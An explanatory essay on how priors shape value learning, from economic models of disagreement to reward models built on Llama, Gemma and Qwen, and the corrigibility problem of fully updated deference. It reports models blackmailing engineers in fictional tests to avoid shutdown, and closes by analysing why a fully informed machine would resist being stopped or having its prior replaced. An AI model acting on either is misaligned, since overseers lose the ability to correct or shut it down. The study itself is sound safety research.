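### Two learners who doubt their signals

Economists have some exact results on how weak the assumptions can be, from a model with one yes-or-no question and signals of uncertain reliability. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) asked whether long shared experience would bring people to the same beliefs, as economists often assume.

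In Ruth's case, the question is whether she values speed (S) or thrift (T), and the signals are her journeys by train or bus. Let ρ be the share of journeys she takes by train in the long run. The standard model fixes this share for each hypothesis, for instance at 73 and 27 per cent. Here, a learner has only a probability density for it, f_S(ρ) if she values speed and f_T(ρ) if she values thrift. After r trains in n journeys, the likelihood of speed is

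$$\int_0^1 \rho^{\,r}(1-\rho)^{n-r} f_S(\rho)\, d\rho$$

and the likelihood of thrift is the same with f_T in place of f_S. When n is large, ρʳ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ʳ is a narrow spike at the observed share. Each integral is then roughly the area of the spike times the density at that share. The area is the same in both and cancels, so the odds tend to a limit:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} \;\to\; \frac{P(S)}{P(T)} \times \frac{f_S(\rho)}{f_T(\rho)}$$

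In the standard model the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the number of journeys, but here it converges to the ratio of the two densities. That ratio is finite and positive if the learner considers every share possible under both hypotheses.

Suppose two machines start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 that Ruth values speed rather than thrift. Both think that the share of her journeys made by train will be either 70 or 30 per cent. They give 70 per cent a probability of 0.9 if she values speed and 0.1 if she values thrift, perhaps because the app might be recording her journeys the wrong way round. The share turns out to be 70 per cent. With probabilities in place of densities, the limiting ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The first machine's odds go from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and the second's go from 4 to 36, a probability of 0.97. The odds are still sixteen times apart,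 and since they now level off instead of growing without limit, the probabilities stay apart too. As with Ruth's travel records, the machines' forecasts merge, since both come to expect 70 per cent trains, but they still disagree about her values.

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, also proves that to restore agreement, both learners need only be certain that the signals are right more often than not. In this example, they would have to be sure that Ruth takes the train on more than half of her journeys if she values speed and on fewer than half if she values thrift. The two densities then never overlap, and both machines learn which she values even if they know nothing more about how reliable she is. By this theorem, "people tend to choose what they prefer" is a sufficient normative assumption for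 this problem.

This certainty gives zero probability to the record being reversed, so if it is reversed, both machines will converge on the wrong answer. Following Cromwell's rule would leave that possibility open, but it would also make Ruth's values unidentified. The engineer has to choose between a prior that might be wrong in a way no data can correct and one that keeps influencing the conclusion however much data arrives.

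### When a tiny doubt has a large effect

Allowing a very small doubt is a compromise that only sometimes brings the learners close together. If the machines reduce the probability of a reversed record from 0.1 to 0.001, they finish at 0.996 and 0.9997, which is close enough for most purposes. But these machines agree on how reliable the signals are. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, there is some way of adding a vanishingly small doubt that leaves the learners far apart, and that both learners will expect this in advance.

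Their construction is easy to adapt to Ruth. The machine that starts at 0.2 assigns 99 per cent probability to her taking the better option between 74.5 and 75.5 per cent of the time. The one that starts at 0.8 assigns 99 per cent probability to a figure between 72.5 and 73.5 per cent. Each spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over all values from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose Ruth values thrift and takes exactly a quarter of her journeys by train.

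| Journeys | Probability of speed, machine expecting about 75% | Probability of speed, machine expecting about 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | less than 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | less than 0.0001 | 0.80 |

For the first few thousand journeys, the second machine attributes the difference between 75 and 73 per cent to chance and correctly concludes that Ruth values thrift. Eventually chance becomes too unlikely an explanation. The only remaining explanation is that the reliability of the signals is unknown, a possibility to which the machine had given 1 per cent probability. In that case, any given share is equally probable under both hypotheses about Ruth's values, so the machine discards what it had learned and returns to its prior.

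Each machine is almost sure that the share will fall within its own range, and therefore that it will learn the truth and the other will not. Their probabilities start 0.6 apart, and each machine expects them to end about 0.68 apart on average, so both expect shared evidence to increase their disagreement. If the doubts and the ranges shrink together and the ranges move closer to each other, the gap takes longer to reappear but ends up just as large.

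The long period of agreement in the middle also occurs more generally. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the standard model leads to agreement, small enough doubts keep the learners in near agreement for as long as one likes. For a machine that will see only a few thousand of Ruth's journeys, this matters more than what happens in the limit.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe cases in which a learner can sensibly do something like retreating to the prior after a surprise. For example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests faulty instruments.

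Whether agreement survives a small doubt depends on how much probability each learner gives to shares far from the expected one. Suppose two learners give even odds that Ruth values speed, but one expects her to choose the better option 90 per cent of the time and the other expects 60. If she values speed, the first learner expects her to take the train 90 per cent of the time. That share is 30 points above what the second learner expects under speed and 50 points above what the second learner expects under thrift. If the second learner's uncertainty around each expected share is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a share of 90 per cent favours speed by about 3,000 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as the curve narrows, so both learners conclude that she values speed.

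If the second learner's density instead falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is (50/30)², or 2.8 to 1, and narrowing the curve doesn't change it. The second learner stops at a probability of 0.74 for speed, while the first is almost certain.

Densities with such heavy tails arise naturally. For example, someone who would use a bell curve but is unsure how wide to make it ends up with a t-distribution. In this family of examples, the lasting gap is large only if the learners' expectations are far apart. With 75 and 73 per cent in place of 90 and 60, the ratio is 576 to 1. The severe result in the table occurs only if learners trust a narrow range and treat everything outside it as uninformative.

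### Diverging on several questions at once

In these examples the learners disagree about Ruth's values because they are unsure how reliable the signals are. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, asks whether shared evidence can drive learners apart on every question at once. By Danenberg's definition, learners polarise when the one who started lower on every dimension moves lower on each and the one who started higher moves higher on each. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had already shown that this cannot happen when the unknown has only one dimension.

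A prior can permanently settle which values a learner infers when the learner is also unsure how feedback reflects those values. Suppose Ruth rates her train journeys with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the button may be wired backwards. A doubtful machine and a trusting machine are both unsure whether she likes trains and whether the button works. Over a long period, most of her ratings are thumbs-up. So either she likes trains and the button works, or she dislikes them and the button is reversed.

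| | Doubtful machine, before | After | Trusting machine, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes trains, button works | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Dislikes trains, button reversed | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Likes trains, button reversed | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Dislikes trains, button works | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| *Likes trains, in total* | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| *Button works, in total* | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/4 |

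The probabilities come from Danenberg's example about economic and immigration policy. The machines' probabilities have diverged on both questions, and more ratings will not bring them back together. The two remaining possibilities, a reward with a planner that expresses it and the opposite reward with a planner that reverses it, are a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

If most of the ratings had been thumbs-down, the same two machines would have come to agree. The remaining possibilities would be that she likes trains and the button is reversed, or that she dislikes them and it works. Each machine considers these equally likely, so both would finish at one half on each question. No other priors could produce polarisation from this evidence either. Exactly one of "likes trains" and "button works" would be true, so every learner's probabilities for the two would have to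 add up to 1. For polarisation, the lower learner's total would have to fall to 1 and the higher learner's would have to rise to 1, which is impossible if the lower learner started with the smaller total.

Danenberg proves a general version for two dimensions with any finite number of levels. Evidence can polarise some pair of learners for good if and only if the set of possibilities it leaves open meets three conditions:

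- **Spanning.** The lowest and highest levels of each dimension must appear both among the possibilities that remain and among those the evidence has ruled out.
- **Balance.** The evidence must not point clearly to high levels on both dimensions or to low levels on both. It would point to high levels if, for some threshold on each dimension, it left open everything above both thresholds and nothing that was at or below both.
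- **No compensation.** The remaining possibilities must not all be trade-offs, with one dimension above its threshold and the other at or below it.

(The proof also excludes borderline cases in which the two priors coincide at some level.) With two levels per dimension, only the set in the table qualifies, where the dimensions are both high or both low. Danenberg suggests that people similarly learn in politics that certain positions go together without learning which package is right. With more levels, other sets qualify too, including some that make the dimensions less closely linked. Danenberg has no complete answer for three or more dimensions.

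### What shared evidence cannot do

The table also shows that the machines do not diverge on everything, since both have doubled their probability that Ruth likes trains *and* the button works. In the long run, evidence only rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so two learners must move in the same direction on each exact combination of answers. Danenberg concludes that lasting polarisation is impossible under a stricter definition that also requires the learners to diverge on joint events such as "high on both dimensions".

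A single observation can produce this stricter kind for a while. Suppose an observation has likelihood 1 if both dimensions are low, 1/2 if both are high and 0 otherwise. A learner's probability for a possibility rises exactly when its likelihood is above the average likelihood under the learner's prior. For someone nearly sure that both are low, that average is close to 1, so their probability for "both high" falls. For someone who put most of their probability on "both high" and a little on the mixed cases, the average can be below 1/2, and then their probability for "both high" rises. But because the likelihoods differ, repeated observations of this kind will eventually settle the matter.

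The strictest definition adds events such as "high on at least one dimension", and no observation can produce this kind of polarisation, even briefly. The lower learner would have to become no less confident of "both low" and no more confident of "both high", which requires the likelihood of "both low" to be at least as great as that of "both high". The higher learner would need the reverse. Both can hold only if the likelihoods are equal and neither learner's probability for these two cases changes. Danenberg extends the argument to all the other cases.

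Polarisation also gets smaller as it becomes more likely. In a symmetric family of examples, both learners give probability 1 − δ to the evidence that will divide them, and that evidence widens the gap between them on each question by δ/2. In the table, δ is one half, so the gap grows by a quarter. If the learners were 90 per cent sure of seeing such evidence, the gap would grow by only 0.05.

These limits apply to learners who keep track of how their uncertainties are linked. Loh and Phelan (2018), in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, study learners who save effort by storing a separate probability for each question and treating the answers as independent. After the thumbs-up ratings, such a machine would store how likely Ruth is to like trains and how likely the button is to work, but not that these are now either both true or both false. They show that if enough of the evidence has more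 than one explanation, learners like this can disagree forever, even about questions that the same evidence would settle for a full Bayesian.

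## Evidence from reward models built on different language models

Every learner so far has had an explicit set of hypotheses and a probability for each. Companies that build chatbots use a different method to teach them what people value. They begin with a *pretrained* language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. To turn it into a reward model, they usually replace the part that predicts tokens with one that gives a whole answer a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry rule to link the scores to people's choices. Nobody writes down a prior, but engineers can train two different pretrained models on the same comparisons and check whether their scores come to agree, as Ruth's two machines did about speed.

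### In what sense pretraining is a prior

When training raises the score of one answer, it also raises the scores of answers the network represents similarly, and pretraining largely determines which answers those are. The training comparisons cover a tiny fraction of what a chatbot might say. For other answers, the scores depend heavily on the similarities learned in pretraining, much as a machine's opinion about Ruth's travel records depended on its prior.

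The analogy is loose. A trained network is one setting of billions of numbers, so it has no prior probability to look up for any particular set of values. Bayes' rule uses each piece of evidence once, and Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the posterior does not depend on the order of the examples. Gradient training adjusts the numbers slightly after each small batch and often goes through the data more than once. Its result can depend on the training method and on which examples came last.

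In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of a language model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answered differently. Each copy saw a different mixture of the two parties' answers. After training, the share of Democratic answers among the copies' partisan answers ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. A second round of the same training, on a roughly even mixture, brought all eleven back to balance. A Bayesian who gave two equally large rounds of data equal weight would still have leaned towards the answers in the first. When Liu and colleagues used two other training methods one after the other, swapping their order also changed the result.

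### Fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the base model

Pretraining has a more exact role when engineers fine-tune a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, a chatbot that maximised the score alone would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

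$$E_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, π₀ is the base model's policy and π is the new one. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

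where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood.

Suppose Ruth asks two chatbots from different companies whether to take the train or the bus. One chatbot's base model recommends the train 20 per cent of the time, and the other's recommends it 80 per cent of the time. Both companies use the same reward model, which scores the train 1 higher than the bus.

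| β | Factor by which the odds on the train rise | Chatbot starting at 20% | Chatbot starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 99.999% |

With β = 1, fine-tuning has the same effect as one of Ruth's train journeys had on the machines in the first section. The machines could watch more journeys, each of which multiplied the odds again, but fine-tuning multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Training for longer brings the chatbots closer to the percentages in the table but does not change them. More human comparisons can make the reward model more accurate, but they do not keep multiplying the odds. The base model's influence becomes negligible only if β is small compared with the differences in reward.

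An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, so Cromwell's rule applies to answers here as it did to values. Fan makes this explicit by assuming that the base policy gives positive probability to everything the new policy might produce. In practice, very small probabilities are a bigger concern than exact zeros, because language models normally give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. Many fine-tuning methods learn only from answers the model itself produces, so an answer with a chance of one in a trillion will almost certainly never be rewarded.

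The formula describes an ideal that practical algorithms only approximate. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain some regularities in these experiments, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model.

So far we have treated the reward r as given. In practice it comes from a network that was itself pretrained, so a base model can influence a chatbot's values through its reward model as well as through its starting policy.

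### Ten public reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much reward models are influenced by the language models they are built on. They used ten leading reward models from a public ranking, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

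To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom". *Communion* covers relationships with others, with words such as "love" and "friends". They varied the wording of the original question to write 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

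The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "best" questions than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "worst" questions. It would not have reversed if the models merely gave high scores to certain kinds of words whatever the question.

The differences had effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a ranking drawn at random from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, so the families overlap a good deal. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. Even the Llama-based models therefore put more communion words than agency words at the top.

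A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. For "best" questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed for "worst" questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of question, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a difference in values.

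Ten models from five developers are a small sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the difference. The researchers' other tests make it unlikely that size explains all of it.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency words higher for "best" questions and Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for "worst" questions. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained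 showed these differences.

They then turned the fine-tuning formula around. If one model had been made from another by KL-regularised fine-tuning, the reward responsible would be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant can depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Nobody made Llama by fine-tuning Gemma, but we can still ask what reward would have done it. The raw ratio is a poor guide because it exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would give. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other gets a large score for a difference nobody would ever see. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with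 ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". With the prompt format used in that training, the measure put all ten at the top of its list.

Applied to the small Gemma and Llama models, it gave "Freedom" the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the words grew with model size in nearly every case. (Because the measure weights tokens by probability, a larger model that was simply more confident in its favourite answer would also widen the gap.)

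This is good evidence that the difference predates the human comparisons. It does not show what caused the difference, since the two families differ in their training text, design and much else.

### The same comparisons from different starting points

Public reward models differ in many ways besides the base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of the same small Llama and Gemma models and kept the comparisons and all the training settings identical. They used one data set of about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a much larger one.

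With the 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed early, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. Training went through the data twice, so by then the models had seen roughly 51,000 pairs once each. The remaining 26,000 new pairs and a full second pass did little to narrow the gap further.

The shared data moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for words such as "accuracy". Two Bayesians with opposed priors would also move in this way.

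The gap between Llama and Gemma largely closed with about 100,000 or more comparison pairs, and the source of the pairs made little difference. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Qwen's gap did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and may have widened. After 106,000 pairs, the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others.

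The researchers also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, to preserve each base model's ability to generate text. The regulariser may also have preserved the base models' preferences, but nobody has yet tested this by training matching models with and without it.

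### Slow washing out or a permanent difference?

The results for Llama and Gemma look like a prior slowly washing out. The earlier formula for a prior's share of an estimate gives a curve of roughly this shape. If the share were 50 per cent after 13,000 pairs, it would be 20 per cent after 51,000, 14 per cent after 77,000 and 11 per cent after 106,000. Most of the fall would come early, and the rest could easily look like a plateau. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has fitted such a curve to the experiments.

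Slow washing out would make sense if the comparisons contained little information about agency and communion, just as most of Ruth's choices contained little about her travel records. People who compare two chatbot answers mostly judge whether they are accurate, useful or well written, and their choice will rarely depend on whether an answer favours freedom or love.

The same formula would put the base model's share at about 2 per cent after 630,000 pairs, so it cannot account for the large gap in the regularised models. It also does not explain why Qwen's gap failed to narrow. The comparisons may not identify this dimension for some base models, or the training procedure may stop a network from moving far enough, whatever the data contain. The experiments do not separate these two explanations, and only the first could apply to a Bayesian learner.

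A gap that remains after 106,000 pairs might close after a million, so these runs do not show that any difference is permanent. To show that, researchers would have to find that the gap stopped shrinking even with much more data, or that the comparisons were equally probable under either set of values. The runs covered three small base models and two dimensions of value. Christian and colleagues say that formal scaling laws for model size and data are still needed, and that many dimensions may require more data.

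The fact that the gap between Llama and Gemma closed also doesn't show that either model is right about the people who supplied the comparisons, since two models can agree and both be wrong. Christian and colleagues compared the models with each other but did not measure how much those people valued agency or communion.

### Honesty and kindness during fine-tuning

A concurrent study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in chatbots themselves. The researchers gave language models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks how it tastes. The scene includes the taster's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses one of eight replies, including hedges such as "not amazing".

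The researchers then fitted a psychological theory of polite speech to the replies. According to the theory, a speaker weighs three aims: being informative, making the listener feel good, and *appearing* to balance the two in a certain way. The fitted weights show how a model trades off honesty and kindness.

The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each on two sets of feedback and with two fine-tuning methods, for eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. After that, Qwen still gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, and less to appearances. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions made the models give more weight to information, while feedback that emphasised harmlessness made them give more weight to kindness. But the feedback changed each model differently and did not make the two converge.

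The exception was the weight that measures how informative, as opposed to kind, the speaker wants to appear. Under PPO, which trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a separate reward model, all four models ended up at roughly 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly, Qwen came close to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced. The reward model that Murthy and colleagues used for PPO was built on Llama 3, and is one of the ten that Christian and colleagues examined. Qwen and Llama were therefore learning from a reward model with the same inherited preferences, so their agreement under PPO does not show that human feedback had overcome the influence of pretraining.

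Each model was trained for only one pass through the feedback, so longer training might have brought them closer. Each had also already received its maker's own instruction training, which could account for part of the lasting difference.

### When feedback addresses the value directly

Feedback aimed at a base model's preferences can easily overturn them. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained Llama-based reward models to favour harmful answers, using 1,000 pairs from a single field. After training on medical pairs, a model preferred the harmful answer in 99 per cent of new medical pairs, 97 per cent of legal pairs and 95 per cent of pairs about sport, but only 55 per cent of those about relationships. The original language model had rated the harmful answer as more likely in just 15 per cent of the legal pairs. A thousand pairs changed preferences across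 several fields, whereas 77,000 ordinary pairs left a gap between Llama and Gemma, so the number of comparisons alone is a poor guide to how much of the prior's influence remains.

The training method also matters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with political opinions, supervised training on example answers could erase an earlier leaning, but DPO preserved much of it. A balanced set of examples left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to balance. For some starting points, no mixture of examples could restore balance when the training sequence included another method, GRPO.

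GRPO samples several answers from the model and reinforces the ones that score best. If nearly all the samples are the same, their scores hardly differ and the model learns little from them. A strong initial leaning can therefore keep the model from getting the feedback that would correct it. A Bayesian with a very small prior does not have this problem, because the evidence they receive does not depend on what they believe.

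When Liu and colleagues tested their models on reworded training questions, the models exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the data. On questions that training had not covered, the answers shifted in the same direction but by less, and making the mixture more one-sided than 70 to 30 had little further effect.

### Beyond the cases used in training

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, met a version of this problem when some of its own models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from other parts of training. They concluded that it arose mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations and did not cover scenarios like these,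 in which the model was acting on its own with software tools. In situations the training did not cover, they think, the model tended to revert to its "pretraining prior", meaning the expectations about AI behaviour that it had absorbed from text, including science fiction.

Two results support this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. Neither result is conclusive, since such stories might help whatever the original cause was. But misbehaviour also fell during later reinforcement learning, which is evidence against this stage having caused it.

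How well the training generalised depended more on its content than on its similarity to the test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best sets of similar scenarios and gave better results on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they do not fully understand why the methods work.

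Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the starting point. They trained pretrained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them alignment training, which teaches the intended behaviour by example. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. This is close to giving two learners different priors and the same evidence, then testing them on a question the evidence doesn't settle.

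Not every change to pretraining has such an effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. It found a stable difference in how later training affected the models' refusals, but no broader difference in values. In a test of how readily the models agreed with a user's views, their ranking changed with the scoring method. Tests of other values showed no differences in a consistent direction.

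Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, too, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

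## How the untested prior steers decisions, and what can limit it

In the language model experiments, the pretrained network filled in whatever the comparisons didn't settle. An explicit Bayesian learner does the same with the part of its prior that evidence can't revise, and we can calculate exactly how that part affects its decisions.

### The objective that remains

Suppose a learner has had so much feedback that it knows φ, the part of a person's values that determines the feedback, and will never learn more about λ, the rest. Let R(a; φ, λ) be the reward of action a. A learner that maximises expected reward then chooses the action with the highest value of

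$$\bar{R}(a) = \int R(a; \varphi^*, \lambda)\; p(\lambda \mid \varphi^*)\; d\lambda$$

where φ* is the true value of φ. This is the average of all the reward functions that fit the feedback, weighted by the unrevisable part of the prior. It is also an ordinary reward function. A learner that is certain of R̄ will take the same actions as one that is divided among a thousand reward functions with R̄ as their average. This holds for long plans too, because the average of several totals is the total of the averages.

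The scale of each reward function also affects the decision. If two hypotheses are equally probable but one has rewards ten times as large, that one dominates the average. Error-free choices don't reveal this scale, so when a machine learns from such choices, the units an engineer picks can determine what it does.

The example of the speed machine and the quiet machine shows how much worse an untested prior can make decisions. Both machines learned from Ruth's journeys that the values she places on speed and quiet add up to 1. The speed machine settled on (1, 0) and the quiet machine on (0, 1). Suppose the true values are (0.2, 0.8), and the operator lets the speed machine design a new service for her. A design is a pair (x₁, x₂), the amounts of speed and quiet, and is worth 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ to Ruth. The amounts must satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1, so each design is a vector of length one, and more speed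 means less quiet.

The speed machine's average reward function is 1 × x₁ + 0 × x₂, so it picks (1, 0), all speed and no quiet. Ruth gets 0.2 from this. The best design for Ruth, about (0.24, 0.97), points in the same direction as her true values and would give her √(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.82.

The machine predicted that Ruth would take the old trains 73 per cent of the time, and she did, so nothing she did ever contradicted it. Her true value for speed is only 1.1 standard deviations from its estimate, so she is not an unusual case under the machine's own model. The loss can also be much larger. If her values were −4 and 5, her journeys would look the same, but the machine's design would be worth −4 to her and the best design 6.4.

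### What a question is worth

One might expect an uncertain machine to ask before acting. Whether it does depends on what it expects to gain from the answer. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is about agents that must pay to observe rewards, estimates the value of information by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one:

$$\text{VOI} = E\,[\,V(\pi_{\text{informed}}) - V(\pi_{\text{ignorant}})\,]$$

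V is the total reward a policy earns, and the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs. The speed machine's beliefs correctly fix the sum of the two values at 1 and give each value a standard deviation of 0.71. It would calculate as follows.

| What the machine could observe before designing the service | Reward it expects from its design | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.00 | – |
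| A million more choices between the old trains and buses | 1.00 | 0 |
| One choice between a fast, noisy train and a slow, quiet coach | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Ruth's exact values | 1.29 | 0.29 |

The million choices are worthless because they would leave the machine's posterior, and so its design, unchanged. But a single choice between the new train and the coach would distinguish between the hypotheses. The machine's estimates would move to (0.5, 0.5) if she took the coach and to about (1.24, −0.24) if she took the train.

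Uncertainty therefore gives a machine reason to ask, wait or act cautiously only if it expects an answer that could change what it does. *Active Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent should never give up reward to learn how rewarding a situation is if it will end up there whatever it does, since that knowledge cannot improve its choices.

Even when a good question is available, the prior affects whether the machine asks it. Suppose that passing on Ruth's travel records is worth 1 if she doesn't mind and −10 if she does, while keeping them private is worth 0. Asking her would reveal whether she minds, but bothering her subtracts 0.05.

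| Probability that she minds | What the machine does if it can't ask | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Passes them on | 0.01 |
| 1% | Passes them on | 0.10 |
| 9% | Passes them on | 0.90 |
| 50% | Keeps them private | 0.50 |
| 99% | Keeps them private | 0.01 |

The machine asks when its probability that she minds is between 0.5 and 95 per cent. Below that range, it passes on the records without asking, and if it is wrong it may never find out. A machine that expects to face the same decision a thousand times has more to gain from asking, so it asks unless its initial probability is below about five in a million or it is almost certain that she minds.

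### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty about values can give a machine a reason to obey an order to stop, but it did not do so in Carey's faulty machines, whose models left out the truth. A different problem, called *fully updated deference*, arises even without that omission.

Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to three reward functions for Ruth. If it plans her week using the right one, the plan is worth 10, and if it uses a wrong one, the plan is worth 0. If Ruth stops the machine and plans the week herself, her plan is worth 6, because she knows what she wants but is a worse planner. Acting on a guess is worth 3.3 on average, so the machine should let her stop it. But if it can first watch her long enough to work out which reward function is right, the expected value of its plan rises to almost 10, which is better than letting her stop it. A machine that can foresee this has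 little reason to let her stop it even at the start.

Preventing the machine from ever finding out which of the three reward functions is right doesn't work either. Stopping is worth 6 under all three only if Ruth would plan a different week under each, and then the machine could learn from watching her plan. If she would plan the same week under all three, the machine could carry out that plan itself, or find one with a higher average. Once it has nothing left to learn, it maximises R̄ and treats any interruption as a loss. It also has a reason to resist engineers who want to give it a better prior, because it would judge the change by its current R̄.

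Supporters of reward uncertainty answer that the problem is the prior. If the prior gives Ruth's true values a reasonable probability, and the feedback identifies them, a fully updated machine knows what she wants. It will refuse to stop only when stopping would be bad by her own standards. People could not easily correct such a machine, but they would not need to. If the machine is wrong that stopping is bad, a more capable one should make that mistake less often.

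Critics doubt both conditions in this answer. They expect engineers to get the prior or the feedback model wrong, or the feedback to leave important values open, which is why they want machines that accept correction. An argument that assumes these problems away doesn't address their concern. Greater capability doesn't help much, since the prior also determines what the machine would count as a mistake. A machine with the speed machine's prior would still choose (1, 0) even if it were far better at designing transport.

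A more moderate defence is that the limit may be a long way off. A machine that still expects to learn a lot from people has some reason to defer to them, and research on human psychology might improve quickly enough that the best available prior is always good enough for the machines of the day. Reward uncertainty would then be useful for a time, though not a complete solution. Both sides seem to accept the mathematics, but they disagree about whether anyone can write down a prior and a feedback model that lead to an acceptable R̄.

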